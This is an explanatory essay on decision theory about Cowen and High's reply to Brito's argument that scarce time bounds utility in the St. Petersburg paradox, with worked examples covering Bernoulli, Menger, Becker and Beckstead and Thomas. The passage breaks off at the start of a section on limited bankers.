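# Cowen and High on time, bounded utility and the St. Petersburg paradox

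## The St. Petersburg game and the appeal of bounded utility

In 1988 the economists Tyler Cowen and Jack High published a short article in *Theory and Decision* about the St. Petersburg paradox, a puzzle debated since 1713. A simple coin-tossing game has an infinite average payoff, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play it. One well-known solution assumes that utility, the measure of how good an outcome is for a person, has a ceiling. Dagobert Brito (1975), in *Becker's theory of the allocation of time and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, had defended such a ceiling on the grounds that enjoying what money buys takes time, and time is limited. Cowen and High rejected this argument. According to Tibor Neugebauer's survey of the literature, *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, they changed the game so that each tails brings the player an extra minute of life along with the money.

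### The game

The player tosses a fair coin until it first lands heads. If that happens on toss $n$, the player wins $2^n$ dollars: 2 dollars on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on without limit. How much is a ticket to play worth?

The oldest rule for pricing a gamble multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Christiaan Huygens gave the standard illustration in 1657. Someone hides 3 shillings in one hand and 7 in the other and offers a choice of hands, and the offer is worth 5 shillings, half of 3 plus half of 7. In the St. Petersburg game the first heads comes on toss $n$ with probability $1/2^n$, so the rule gives

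$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 2+\tfrac{1}{4}\cdot 4+\tfrac{1}{8}\cdot 8+\dots = 1+1+1+\dots$$

Every possible outcome adds one dollar to the expected payoff, and there are infinitely many outcomes, so the sum is infinite. A person who valued the game by its expected payoff would pay any price for a ticket.

Yet half of all games pay 2 dollars, and three quarters pay no more than 4. To win more than 25 dollars, the player has to start with four tails in a row, which happens once in sixteen games. If the first heads comes on the fortieth toss, the prize is about 1.1 trillion dollars. The chance of winning that prize is about one in 1.1 trillion, but the prize adds as much to the expected payoff as the 2-dollar prize does.

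The philosopher Ian Hacking guessed that few people would pay even 25 dollars to play, and many commentators agree, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. The limited evidence suggests that people would pay even less. Neugebauer cites a finance textbook's survey of a group of students, in which most said they would pay two or three dollars and nobody went above eight. Those students had no money at stake. In an experiment by James Cox and colleagues, which Neugebauer also describes, thirty people could use their own money to play versions that stopped after at most nine tosses. Each version cost 25 cents less than its expected payoff, but most people were unwilling to play. So people hold back even when the experimenter can afford the largest prize, and their reluctance can't come only from doubts about who would pay out a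 trillion dollars.

The Swiss mathematician Nicolas Bernoulli posed the puzzle, using a die, in a letter to his French colleague Pierre Rémond de Montmort in September 1713. Montmort replied that the problem had "no difficulty", then promised to write about it, then pleaded that he was absent-minded and lazy, and never sent a solution (*Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game*, translated by Richard Pulskamp, 2013). Gabriel Cramer, a young mathematician from Geneva, replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolas's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the coin version in 1738 in the proceedings of the academy in St. Petersburg, hence the name. Cramer and Daniel Bernoulli both set the prizes at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, half the size of the prizes here, so some of their figures need doubling to match.

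### Daniel Bernoulli's answer

Daniel Bernoulli's paper, which appeared in English in 1954 as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, starts from a different gamble. A very poor man gets a lottery ticket that will pay either nothing or 20,000 ducats, with equal chances. Bernoulli thought the man would not be foolish to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. The expected payoff is 10,000 ducats for either man, so if both judgments are right, a gamble's worth must differ from its expected payoff and depend on what the money would do for the person who gets it.

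Bernoulli therefore replaced each payoff with its utility. Multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results gives what economists now call expected utility. He proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to what a person already owns, so one more ducat adds half as much utility for someone who has twice as many. Utility is then a logarithmic function of wealth, and every doubling of a fortune adds the same amount of utility, whether from 2 dollars to 4 or from 2 million to 4 million.

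Take the simplest case, a player with no other wealth. A prize of $2^n$ dollars has utility $\ln 2^n = n\ln 2$, and the expected utility of the game is

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{n\ln 2}{2^n}=2\ln 2\approx 1.39,$$

because the numbers $n/2^n$ add up to 2. The sure sum with that same utility is 4 dollars, since $\ln 4 = 2\ln 2$. This is the game's certainty equivalent, the amount that the player values exactly as much as the gamble. It grows with wealth, though slowly. When Bernoulli's figures are doubled to fit the larger prizes, the game is worth about 6 dollars to someone who owns 20 and about 12 dollars to someone who owns 2,000.

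These are sensible numbers, close to what people say they would pay. Bernoulli found them without putting a ceiling on utility. The logarithm grows without limit, but slowly enough relative to the shrinking probabilities that expected utility stays finite.

### Menger's construction

The trouble is that this victory depends on the prizes. In 1934 the Austrian mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that someone who offers the game can make them grow faster. Suppose that the first heads on toss $n$ pays $e^{2^n}$ dollars instead of $2^n$. The logarithm of that prize is exactly $2^n$, so each outcome now adds $2^n/2^n = 1$ unit of utility, and the sum is again $1+1+1+\dots$

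| First heads on toss | Probability | Original prize (dollars) | Adds to expected log utility | Menger's prize (dollars) | Adds to expected log utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.35 | 7.39 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.35 | 54.60 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8 | 0.26 | 2,981 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 16 | 0.17 | 8.9 million | 1 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 32 | 0.11 | 79 trillion | 1 |

A different slow-growing function doesn't help. Cramer had suggested using the square root of the prize as its utility, but if the prize for toss $n$ is $4^n$ dollars, its utility is $2^n$ and the expected utility is again infinite. The same method works for any utility function that rises without limit. For every $n$, some amount of money has a utility of at least $2^n$, and making that amount the prize for toss $n$ gives the game infinite expected utility.

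Infinite expected utility is as awkward as an infinite expected payoff. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) points out that if a game gives a person with logarithmic utility infinite expected utility, that person should prefer even a tiny fraction of its payoff to any fixed sum. Multiplying every prize by one billionth only subtracts a constant from each logarithm, so the expected utility is still infinite.

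The physicist Ole Peters criticizes Menger's argument in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011). Menger wrote the prize as $We^{2^n}-W$, where $W$ is the player's wealth, and Peters points out that even the worst outcome then pays about 6.3 times that wealth. A player who stakes an entire fortune on this game can't lose, so Menger's remark that no normal person would risk a fortune on it is mistaken. Peters also includes the ticket price in the calculation. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a player with logarithmic utility will refuse any price that might leave them with nothing, so the price they will pay is limited. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) concludes from the same point that logarithmic utility, carefully interpreted, can handle the games that Menger thought ruled it out.

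The objection is correct about Menger's prizes, but other prizes easily avoid it. The game could pay a flat 2 dollars if heads comes within the first ten tosses, and Menger's prizes only after that. Expected utility would still be infinite, since removing ten terms from an endless sum of ones leaves an endless sum of ones. A player with logarithmic utility would now give up a whole fortune for the ticket, because the worst outcome still leaves 2 dollars. That outcome occurs in 1,023 games out of 1,024, which makes the choice at least as strange as the original puzzle.

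Most economists accepted Menger's conclusion in any case, and Paul Samuelson called Menger's paper a modern classic. But as Peters documents, the conclusion ruled out many of the utility functions that economists find most convenient, including the logarithm.

### What a ceiling does

Suppose instead that utility never exceeds some number $B$. Whatever the prizes $x_1, x_2, x_3,\dots$ may be, expected utility obeys

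$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{u(x_n)}{2^n}\;\le\;\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{B}{2^n}=B,$$

because the probabilities add up to one. Menger's recipe now breaks down at a definite step. If the ceiling is 1,000 units, the tenth prize would have to be worth 1,024, and no amount of money is worth that much. This is why a ceiling has an appeal that no particular curve can match: it deals with every version of the game at once, including the ones nobody has thought of yet.

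Cramer had worked out an example two centuries before Menger. He supposed that a sensible man would get no more satisfaction from any larger sum than from $2^{24}$ coins, about 16.8 million. With the prizes used here, and with utility equal to money up to that point, the first 24 outcomes add one dollar each. Every later outcome counts as $2^{24}$ dollars, and the chance of getting past toss 24 is $1/2^{24}$, so all of them together add just one dollar more. The game is worth 25 dollars. (Cramer, with his smaller prizes, got 13.)

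That is Hacking's figure, but the match is not very impressive, because each doubling of the ceiling adds only a dollar to the value. A ceiling a thousand times higher would make the game worth about 35 dollars, still a modest sum. Lowering the value to 8 dollars, the most that any of the textbook's students would pay, would require a ceiling of 128 dollars, and nobody thinks that 10,000 dollars is no better than 128. The small bids need some other explanation, such as the diminishing value of money that Cramer and Bernoulli described. The ceiling is useful because it keeps the game's value finite even if the prizes are made bigger.

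Cramer himself doubted the flat version, conceding that a hundred million gives more pleasure than ten million, though not ten times as much. Neugebauer likewise argues that people offered a choice between an enormous sum and double that sum would surely take the double, if only to pass it on to their children. But utility can keep rising and still be bounded. Let the utility of $x$ dollars be $x/(x+1{,}000{,}000)$. A million dollars then has utility 0.5, and more money is always better, but no amount reaches 1. Someone with this utility function would always take the double, and Menger's recipe would still fail.

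Such a person has some odd preferences. Nine million dollars has utility 0.9 on this scale, so the person would prefer a sure nine million to a gamble with a 90 percent chance of any sum, even the whole wealth of the world, and a 10 percent chance of nothing. Raising the ceiling only moves the oddity to larger sums. Any bounded utility function implies that beyond some point a person will not accept even a small risk of losing what they already have, no matter what is on offer. Some readers will find that reasonable, but it is a substantive claim about what people value, and it could be false.

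In 1970 Kenneth Arrow proposed treating a rational person's utility as bounded because "such an assumption is needed to avoid" the paradox, as quoted in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*. That is a reason to want utility to be bounded, but it doesn't help someone who suspects that utility is unbounded and that the fault lies in the rule of maximising expected utility. Certain axioms of rational choice also imply that utility is bounded, but someone who doubts that conclusion can doubt the axioms too.

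An independent reason to think utility is bounded would have to be a fact about people or their world that keeps utility from rising forever. Yukalov (2021), in *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox*, mentions one candidate from neuroscience, that the sensation of value may level off because neurons can fire only so fast. The obvious objection to any argument from satiety is that people can turn to something different. According to the older encyclopedia entry, a person who is sick of ice cream can still enjoy Mozart, and the very rich seem always to find something new to want. Brito's argument from time, if it works, avoids this objection because listening to Mozart also takes time. Cowen and High disagree with him over whether the shortness of life puts a ceiling on utility or only limits what a person can get out of money.

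## The case that limited time gives the game a finite value

Limited time affects the St. Petersburg game in two ways. Brito's consumption-time argument for a ceiling on utility concerns the time a winner needs to enjoy the prize. The playing-time argument is that nobody lives long enough to toss a coin forever, so nobody can win the prizes for the longest runs of tails.

People often confuse the argument that the coin flipping may take too long with the argument that scarce time limits how much a person can enjoy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the first to Brito, but Neugebauer reports that Brito used the scarcity of time to justify a bounded utility function. The title of Brito's article fits Neugebauer's account better, because it refers to a theory of how people allocate their time. The distinction matters because the two arguments imply very different values for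 the game and face different objections.

### Becker's model

Gary Becker, an economist then at Columbia University, developed the theory in Brito's title. Becker (1965), in *A Theory of the Allocation of Time*, pointed out that using goods also takes time. Traditional economics had treated the goods that people buy as the source of their utility, so a household was limited only by its budget. In Becker's model, people combine goods with their own time to produce what they enjoy, which he called commodities, and utility depends only on those. Seeing a play, for example, takes actors, a script, a theatre and the playgoer's time, and sleeping takes a bed, a house and time.

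Let $Z_i$ be the amount of commodity $i$ that a person enjoys, and suppose that each unit of it uses up $b_i$ units of goods and $t_i$ hours. The person then faces a money limit and a time limit:

$$\sum_i p_i b_i Z_i = V + wT_w \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i t_i Z_i = T - T_w .$$

Here $p_i$ is the price of the goods, $V$ is income from sources other than work, $w$ is the hourly wage, $T_w$ is the number of hours worked and $T$ is all the time there is. Becker noted that these are really a single limit, because a person can turn time into money by working longer. Combining them gives

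$$\sum_i (p_i b_i + t_i w)\,Z_i = V + wT,$$

so the full cost of a night at the theatre is the ticket plus the wages that the playgoer could have earned.

Becker wanted to explain working hours and queues, not gambles. But suppose that $V$ becomes enormous, as it would for someone who tossed forty tails in a row. The winner can turn money back into time by working less, but only until working hours reach zero. From then on, extra money can't buy back any more hours, and the time limit becomes

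$$\sum_i t_i Z_i \le T .$$

This expression doesn't include money. Someone with 50 years of 16-hour days ahead has 292,000 waking hours, enough for about 97,000 three-hour plays. At 100 dollars a ticket, a winner who did nothing but go to the theatre would run out of time after spending about 9.7 million dollars.

The same holds for any mixture of finitely many commodities if each takes some time. No $Z_i$ can then exceed $T/t_i$, so a continuous utility function has a highest value on the feasible combinations, and this is the ceiling. Muller and Marwala (2019), in *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox*, summarise the idea as even infinite rewards bringing only finite utility, because a life is finite. They list Cowen and High among its supporters, although according to Neugebauer, Cowen and High rejected it.

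### A small example

To illustrate the ceiling with invented numbers, suppose each unit of enjoyment takes one dollar and one unit of time, and the player has 100 units of time left and no other money. A prize of $x$ dollars then has utility $x$ up to 100, and utility 100 beyond that.

The first six prizes, from 2 to 64 dollars, are all small enough to enjoy in full, and each adds one unit to expected utility as before. The seventh prize is 128 dollars, which is more than the player has time for. From there on every prize has utility 100, and the chance of getting that far is 1/64. The expected utility of the game is

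$$6+\frac{100}{64}\approx 7.56 .$$

Utility equals money below 100 dollars, so the certainty equivalent is 7.56 dollars. A player with 200 units of time would value the game at 8.56 dollars, and one with 50 units would value it at 6.56 dollars. Each doubling of the available time adds one dollar to the game's value, just as each doubling of Cramer's ceiling does.

Only the first two of Menger's prizes are below 100 dollars, so the expected utility is about 3.69 + 13.65 + 25, or 42.

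### Can money improve an hour?

The example assumes that a person can spend only one dollar per unit of time, and a critic of Brito should question that assumption first. An hour in a good restaurant is better than an hour in a bad one. If money can always make an hour better, a fixed number of hours doesn't limit utility.

Becker assumed fixed proportions of goods and time only in the first part of his article. Suppose instead that a person can make up for scarce time with more money, and that enjoyment equals $\sqrt{xT}$, where $x$ is money and $T$ is time. With 100 units of time, this is $10\sqrt{x}$. Time is as scarce as before, but quadrupling the money now always doubles the enjoyment, so enjoyment has no upper limit. This is Cramer's square-root utility, which gives the original game a certainty equivalent of about 5.83 dollars, but prizes of $4^n$ dollars still make expected utility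 infinite.

*Time as the Ultimate Source of Utility* (Zeckhauser 1973) seems at first to support Brito. Richard Zeckhauser, a Harvard economist, thought that Becker had treated time too much as a constraint. He argued that how people spend their time is the only ultimate source of utility, and that a good has value only to the extent that someone can combine it with time. Goods help by making better situations possible. For example, a poor man without a yacht can't spend his days sailing one.

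But this view limits the number of hours in a life, not how good each hour can be. Some of Zeckhauser's examples even count against such a ceiling. A man who owns a big house enjoys being known as its owner whatever he is doing, so the house can improve every hour of his day without taking up any of them. People also get pleasure from things they aren't using, by remembering them or looking forward to them. A change of activity can also be worth a lot in itself, which is another advantage for a rich person with many activities to choose from.

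The game theorist Robert Aumann made a related point in 1977, in the same journal that had published Brito's article. In a passage quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he says that the prize need not be a commodity. A lottery ticket might lead to an open-ended activity, such as entering a monastery, climbing a mountain or doing research with spectacular results, and so to sensations the winner has never had before. These activities all take time, as Brito could reply, but that doesn't tell us how good the time can get.

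The best reply open to Brito is that there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy an hour. Zeckhauser assumes that continual bliss is impossible, and Yukalov mentions a limit on how fast neurons can fire, which would be a physical reason for thinking so. If lifetime utility is the sum of what the hours are worth, and the best possible hour is worth $q$, then a person with $T$ hours can't have a lifetime utility above $qT$.

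This is a respectable position, but the shortness of life is now only half of the argument. If enjoyment per hour ($q$) has no limit, a short life can hold any amount of enjoyment, and if the length of life ($T$) has no limit, a long enough life can. Someone who doubts that $q$ has a maximum will not be persuaded by the fact that life is short.

### Longer lives and other people

Money can also buy time. A rich winner can pay other people to cook, clean and stand in queues, and can afford better doctors. Brito's argument is stronger here, because servants can't free more than 24 hours a day and no doctor can keep a patient alive for centuries. If every player of the toy game got 30 extra units of time for free, the ceiling would rise from 100 to 130, but the value of the game would rise only from 7.56 to 8.02 dollars. So Brito can accept that money lengthens life, as long as there is a limit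 to how much. Zeckhauser explicitly excluded choices that lengthen life from his article, while Cowen and High made extra life part of the prize.

A winner might also give money away. Neugebauer's objection to a flat ceiling, that people would want the larger sum for their children, seems to apply here too. But the children's time is also limited, as is everyone else's. Suppose that the player cares about some group of people, each with 100 units of time, as much as about themselves, and shares out the prize so that none of it is wasted.

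| Who enjoys the prize | Ceiling on utility | Value of the game (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| The player alone | 100 | 7.56 |
| 1,000 people | 100,000 | 17.53 |
| 8 billion people | 800 billion | 40.46 |

Even a player who cared equally about everyone alive would pay only about 40 dollars. This defence is surprisingly good, but it fails if the number of people who might benefit has no limit, as with a fund that pays out to every future generation. It also fails for a player who wants something that takes up nobody's time, such as the survival of a forest that no one will visit. Expected utility theory allows such preferences, because utilities can represent whatever a person prefers, not just what they will live to enjoy. That person's utility might still be bounded for some reason other than the shortness of life.

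### The time it takes to toss the coin

The playing-time argument does not depend on a theory of enjoyment. Neugebauer names the eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon, David Durand (1957) and Warren Weaver (1963) among those who have cited lack of time as a limit on the game.

Buffon's own calculation, which appears in English in Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010), *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*, is about playing many games. He had a child play 2,048 of them, and the average prize was just under five écus, or just under ten dollars with the larger prizes used here. Buffon saw that a longer series should have a higher average because it would start to include rare big wins. He calculated that each doubling of the number of games adds half an écu to the average, and that a series of 1,048,576 games should average about ten écus.

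But he objected that a series that long would take more than 13 years at two minutes a game and six hours a day. (It would take nearly 16.) He therefore stuck to five écus. The limit on playing time restricts the average that a player can hope to see in a lifetime, but the expected payoff of a single game is still infinite.

Suppose that in a single game each toss takes ten seconds and the player can keep going for 50 years without a break. That allows about 158 million tosses. If the player gets nothing when heads hasn't come up by then, each possible toss adds one dollar to the expected payoff, as in the endless game, for a total of about 158 million dollars.

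Impatience gives a finite value in another way. A dollar that comes later is worth less than a dollar now, and a long run of tails delays the prize. If the value of a future dollar falls at a continuous rate of 5 percent a year, it falls by a tiny fraction $r$ during each toss, about 1.6 parts in 100 million. Even with no limit on the player's life, the game is then worth

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{2^n e^{-rn}}{2^n}=\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}e^{-rn}\approx\frac{1}{r}\approx 63\text{ million dollars.}$$

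Applying the 50-year limit as well brings it down to about 58 million.

These values are finite, but they don't explain why people won't pay 25 dollars. A value of 25 dollars would require a limit of 25 tosses, which take a little over four minutes. Lack of time hardly ever affects a real game, since the average game lasts two tosses, or 20 seconds. Even a billion-dollar prize takes only five minutes to win. The chance that a game lasts more than an hour is about one in $10^{108}$. The lifetime limit removes only outcomes far less likely than that, and those outcomes account for nearly all of the expected payoff.

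If the game pays larger prizes of $4^n$ dollars, discounting at 5 percent no longer makes its value finite, because the terms of the sum grow instead of shrinking. The 50-year limit still gives a finite value, but that value has more than 47 million digits.

### One draw in place of many tosses

The playing-time argument also has a weakness, because the game doesn't need repeated coin tosses. It only requires that the prize of $2^n$ dollars have probability $1/2^n$, and as Neugebauer points out, a single random draw can determine the prize.

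Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, describes how to play the game with a single random number, as part of a reply to Peters's use of averages over time. The number is between 0 and 1 and is written in binary. Half of these numbers have their first 1 in the first binary place, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. These are the same as the probabilities that the first heads comes on the first, second or third toss. The number 0.3, for example, begins 0.01 in binary, so it wins the prize for first getting heads on the second toss, 4 dollars. Varma suggests getting the random number from the moment at which an unstable atomic nucleus decays.

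The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two more ways to fit the game into a limited time. The first is a video of tosses made yesterday, with each interval between tosses half as long as the one before, so that even infinitely many fit into an hour. The coin would eventually have to spin faster than light. For readers who object to this, the entry replaces the coin with a dart thrown at a line. The dart has a probability of 1/2 of landing in the first half, 1/4 in the next quarter, and so on.

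A real device would be limited instead by its precision. An instrument that measures the moment of decay to 50 binary places can distinguish only 50 winning outcomes, so a game played with it has an expected payoff of 50 dollars. Varma accepts that measurements have limited accuracy, but he sets aside both this limit and the finite number of tosses in a lifetime because physical constraints get rid of the paradox "too easily". That seems right for a puzzle about the rule of maximising expected utility. Following the rule should lead to sensible choices about a game that someone can clearly describe, and we learn little about what is wrong with the rule from a value that drops from 158 million dollars to 50 when the equipment changes.

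Neugebauer also suggests, as a last resort, that the player could stop tossing after winning more than they could spend in a lifetime, say after 1,000 tails. But if extra money is useless beyond some point because life is too short to spend it, then the consumption-time argument is correct and the game has a finite value.

Brito's argument still holds when a single draw decides the game. A player who learns the result at once still has only 100 units of time to enjoy the money, so the toy game is still worth 7.56 dollars. To get around that limit, the prize would have to include more time as well as more money.

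## Cowen and High's reply: a game that also pays in extra life

Cowen and High's game, with its extra minute of life for every tails, offers a prize of this kind.

The five-page article came out in November 1988, when Cowen was 26 and had earned a doctorate at Harvard the year before, according to Cowen's *Vita*. This account of the argument relies on Neugebauer's one-sentence summary in a footnote.

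A ceiling on utility would solve the paradox, and Brito infers one from the limited time people have to enjoy money. Cowen and High's reply, filled out, is that a game can award extra time as well as money. The time winners had left when they bought the ticket then no longer limits how much they can gain, so Brito's reason for a ceiling fails.

In the toy example, a player with $x$ dollars and $T$ units of time has utility

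$$u(x,T)=\min(x,T).$$

Brito keeps $T$ fixed, so utility can't exceed it. Cowen and High let $T$ grow along with $x$, so the formula no longer bounds utility.

This reply concedes more to Brito than the objection that money can always improve an hour does. Cowen and High can accept that there is a best possible hour, because a player who keeps getting more hours doesn't need them to get better. Their argument only removes one reason for thinking that utility is bounded, which doesn't show that it is unbounded. Neugebauer doesn't report whether they expected anyone to find a better reason.

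### Which side the article is on

Some later papers, including Muller and Marwala's, can give the opposite impression by counting Cowen and High among those who solve the paradox by limiting time.

Neugebauer is probably the better guide. Muller and Marwala only list the names, while Neugebauer describes a specific game and explains what Cowen and High used it for. Neugebauer makes small mistakes, such as dating Brito's article to 1976 instead of 1975, but it is hard to see how anyone could get a game that pays in minutes of life from an article defending Brito.

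Aumann doesn't belong on Muller and Marwala's list either. Neugebauer counts Aumann among the supporters of bounded utility, but Aumann's remarks about monasteries and mountains don't support the idea that a short life limits how good a prize can be.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Cowen and High's article, *Time, Bounded Utility, and the St. Petersburg Paradox*, in its bibliography but doesn't discuss it, so readers of the entry see Brito's argument, in the version about slow coin-tossing, without the reply.

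### One more minute for each tails

How much difference does the extra time make? Suppose that the player in the toy example starts with 100 units of time and gets one more for each tails. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, the player has already thrown $n-1$ tails and so has $99+n$ units of time. The first six prizes still add one unit each to expected utility. From the seventh toss on, time is what limits the player, and the total is

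$$6+\sum_{n=7}^{\infty}\frac{99+n}{2^n}=6+\frac{107}{64}\approx 7.67 .$$

Without the extra time, the game was worth 7.56 dollars, so the bonus adds 11 cents. A player who throws forty tails and then heads wins about 2.2 trillion dollars and gets forty extra units of time to spend the money. Most players get far less, since the average game has only one tails.

A more generous rate doesn't change the result much. If every tails brought 100 units, as much time as the player started with, the game would still be worth only about 11 dollars. The value stays finite because the probability of getting the extra time halves with each toss, while the extra time grows only by a fixed amount. It would stay finite even if the extra time nearly doubled with each toss.

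| Extra time if the first heads comes on toss $n$ | Value of the game (dollars) |
|---|---|
| None | 7.56 |
| 1 unit for each tails | 7.67 |
| 100 units for each tails | 11.15 |
| $1.9^n$ units | 21.00 |
| $2^n$ units | Infinite |

So an extra minute of life for each tails defeats the playing-time argument but not the consumption-time argument. If a toss takes ten seconds, every tails takes ten seconds of the player's life and adds sixty, so the player never runs out of time to finish the game. This removes the limit of 158 million tosses in 50 years, and the expected payoff is infinite again.

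Neugebauer writes that the extra minutes remove "any time constraints in the gamble", in a footnote to a sentence about games that might never end. That is true of the time it takes to toss the coin, but not of the time it takes to spend a trillion dollars. Perhaps Cowen and High had both problems in mind, or perhaps the minute simplifies what they wrote. Either way, their reply to Brito needs prizes of time that grow much faster.

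### Prizes of time that keep doubling

Suppose the player wins $2^n$ dollars and $2^n$ extra units of time if the first heads comes on toss $n$. The player always has enough time to enjoy the whole prize, so its utility is $2^n$. Each toss again adds one unit to expected utility, which is therefore infinite.

The prize has to include both money and time. If the game offered only time, a player with 100 dollars could never have a utility above 100, because the money would run out first.

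The toy example also assumes that every unit of time adds as much utility as the last. Suppose instead that each doubling of a life adds the same amount of utility, so that a life of $T$ years, with enough money to last it, has utility $\log_2 T$. Doubling the prize at each step then no longer makes the expected utility of the game infinite. A life of $2^n$ years has utility $n$, so the expected utility is only 2.

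Menger's construction deals with this just as it dealt with Bernoulli's logarithm. If the first heads comes on toss $n$, the player gets a life of $2^{2^n}$ years, which has utility $2^n$. The first four prizes are lives of 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 years, and the fifth lasts about 4.3 billion years, almost as long as the Earth has existed. Every prize adds one unit to expected utility. Every life is finite, so the game doesn't need to offer anyone immortality.

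The same method works whenever lifetime utility grows without limit as life gets longer. But if lifetime utility is itself bounded, no prize of extra time can make the game's expected utility infinite, so the reply to Brito depends on how the value of a life changes with its length.

### Trading years for risk

The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2020) approach that question with a story in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*. God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next ticket is for 100 years, with a probability another 0.1 percent lower, and so on. After 50,000 swaps the person holds a ticket for $10^{50{,}000}$ years that has less than a one in $10^{21}$ chance of working, and dies shortly afterwards.

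If every year is worth the same, each swap multiplies the ticket's expected value by 9.99, and the person should accept every swap. Beckstead and Thomas call this attitude reckless. A reckless person would give up a guaranteed 100 years for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a long enough life.

A ceiling on utility stops the swaps early. Suppose that $x$ extra years have utility $x/(x+100)$, which never reaches 1. This person accepts five swaps, ending with a 99.5 percent chance of 100,000 years, and refuses the sixth, a 99.4 percent chance of a million. They would still refuse if the devil raised the offer to a billion years or any other number. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid.

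People with unbounded utility sometimes refuse the devil too. If the utility of a prize is the number of digits in the years it gives, so that 10 years count as 2 and 100 years as 3, the swaps stop being worthwhile after about a thousand swaps. But because this utility has no upper limit, the devil can get the person swapping again by making the prizes grow faster, as Menger did.

Beckstead and Thomas show that anyone who is neither timid nor reckless must have non-transitive preferences, meaning that they can prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C. Someone who isn't timid will always accept some small extra risk for a large enough gain. Enough of these trades lead from a sure prize to a tiny chance of a vast one, and if the person's preferences are transitive, they must prefer the tiny chance, which is reckless. Someone who maximises expected value is timid if the value they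 assign to outcomes has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

This is awkward for both sides. A game that pays in money and time can have infinite expected utility only for a player who is reckless about years of life, and many people will think that no sensible person is. Brito's side has to defend the person who turns down a billion years over a tenth of a percent. But Cowen and High have less to prove, because they don't need to show that a longer life is always better by enough to make the expected utility infinite. They only need to show that the shortness of actual lives isn't evidence against this.

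### Boredom and impatience

A defender of the ceiling can answer that extra years lose their value because a very long life becomes tedious. Beckstead and Thomas mention boredom as a possible defence of timidity about years of life and cite the philosopher Bernard Williams for a sophisticated view of this kind, though they are sceptical.

Boredom has to be severe to produce a ceiling. If each century is half as good as the one before, a life of any length is worth less than twice its first century. But if life becomes dull and then stays equally dull, with each dull century worth a hundredth of a good one, a hundred dull centuries are worth as much as one good century, and a long enough life can be worth any amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia also asks why the value of days in Heaven would have to diminish at all.

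This defence also has little to do with Brito's argument. Brito's trillionaire is short of time and would gladly swap most of the fortune for another year, whereas another year is worth almost nothing to the bored trillionaire, who already has so many. People could well move from the first condition to the second as their lives got longer, but once the game's prizes include extra life, only boredom can limit utility.

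Boredom also doesn't carry over from one person to another. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the choice between timidity and recklessness also arises for other goods, such as saving lives. Suppose the game gives one extra unit of good life to each of $2^n$ strangers. None of them lives long enough to get bored, and for a player who cares about them all equally, the expected utility is infinite. For large enough $n$, $2^n$ exceeds the world's population, but Beckstead and Thomas suggest imagining an infinite population.

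Boredom doesn't give utility a lower bound either. A game could inflict $2^n$ days of misery if the first heads comes on toss $n$. Someone who thinks that happiness fades with time has no particular reason to think that misery does, and without a lower bound, the expected utility of this game is minus infinity. According to Neugebauer, Arrow concluded that utility must have both an upper and a lower bound. Unlike boredom, a short life would provide both, since it also limits how long anyone can suffer.

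Impatience could also put a ceiling on utility. If a person values each year 1 percent less than the year before, even an endless life is worth only 100 times its first year. At 5 percent, it is worth only 20 times as much. But there is no ceiling if the discounting is milder, so that the tenth year counts for a tenth of the first, the hundredth for a hundredth, and so on. A million years are then worth about 14 times the first year, and the total keeps growing without limit, though extremely slowly. Menger's construction would still work in that case, but it would need absurdly long lives.

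People often discount later years because they may not live to see them. Here the prize is survival itself, so that reason doesn't apply and the defender has to rely on pure impatience. Cowen later opposed discounting between generations, including in *Against the Social Discount Rate*, a 1992 chapter with the philosopher Derek Parfit. But someone could accept impatience about their own future and still reject caring less about people born later. Utility does have a ceiling for a person who discounts steeply enough, even if that person could live forever.

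### Who could deliver the years?

The practical objection is that nobody can hand out extra centuries of life. The Stanford Encyclopedia answers the similar objection about money by saying that a central bank could give the player a blank cheque and create whatever sum the player wins, but no institution can create years of life. If, as Lloyd Shapley argued, people doubt offers of money that nobody could honour, they have even better reason to doubt an offer of extra life.

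But this is a reason to distrust the offer. It doesn't settle how good the prize would be, since people can prefer a thousand good years to a hundred without expecting anyone to provide them.

Distrusting the promise does not always make the game's value finite. The Stanford entry reports an argument by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson that any fixed chance of the promise being kept, however small, leaves the expected utility infinite. If a player gives the doubling prizes of money and time a one-in-a-billion chance of being genuine, the expected utility is one billionth of an infinite sum, which is still infinite.

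The result changes if the player finds bigger promises harder to believe. Suppose the money is certain but the chance of actually getting $2^n$ extra units of time is $1/2^n$. The offer of extra time then adds less than a cent to the value of the toy game. The player puts a finite value on the game however fast the prizes grow, as long as the chance of getting any amount of extra time falls in proportion to the amount. Such a player can still believe that a life twice as long is twice as good.

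## Other ways to a finite value, tested against a prize of extra life

Cowen and High's reply to Brito still leaves many ways to give the St. Petersburg game a finite value. These rely on the banker's limited funds, on ignoring very small chances, on how wealth grows, or on a ceiling on utility that doesn't depend on time. Most of them still work when the prize includes extra life.

### A banker who can't pay

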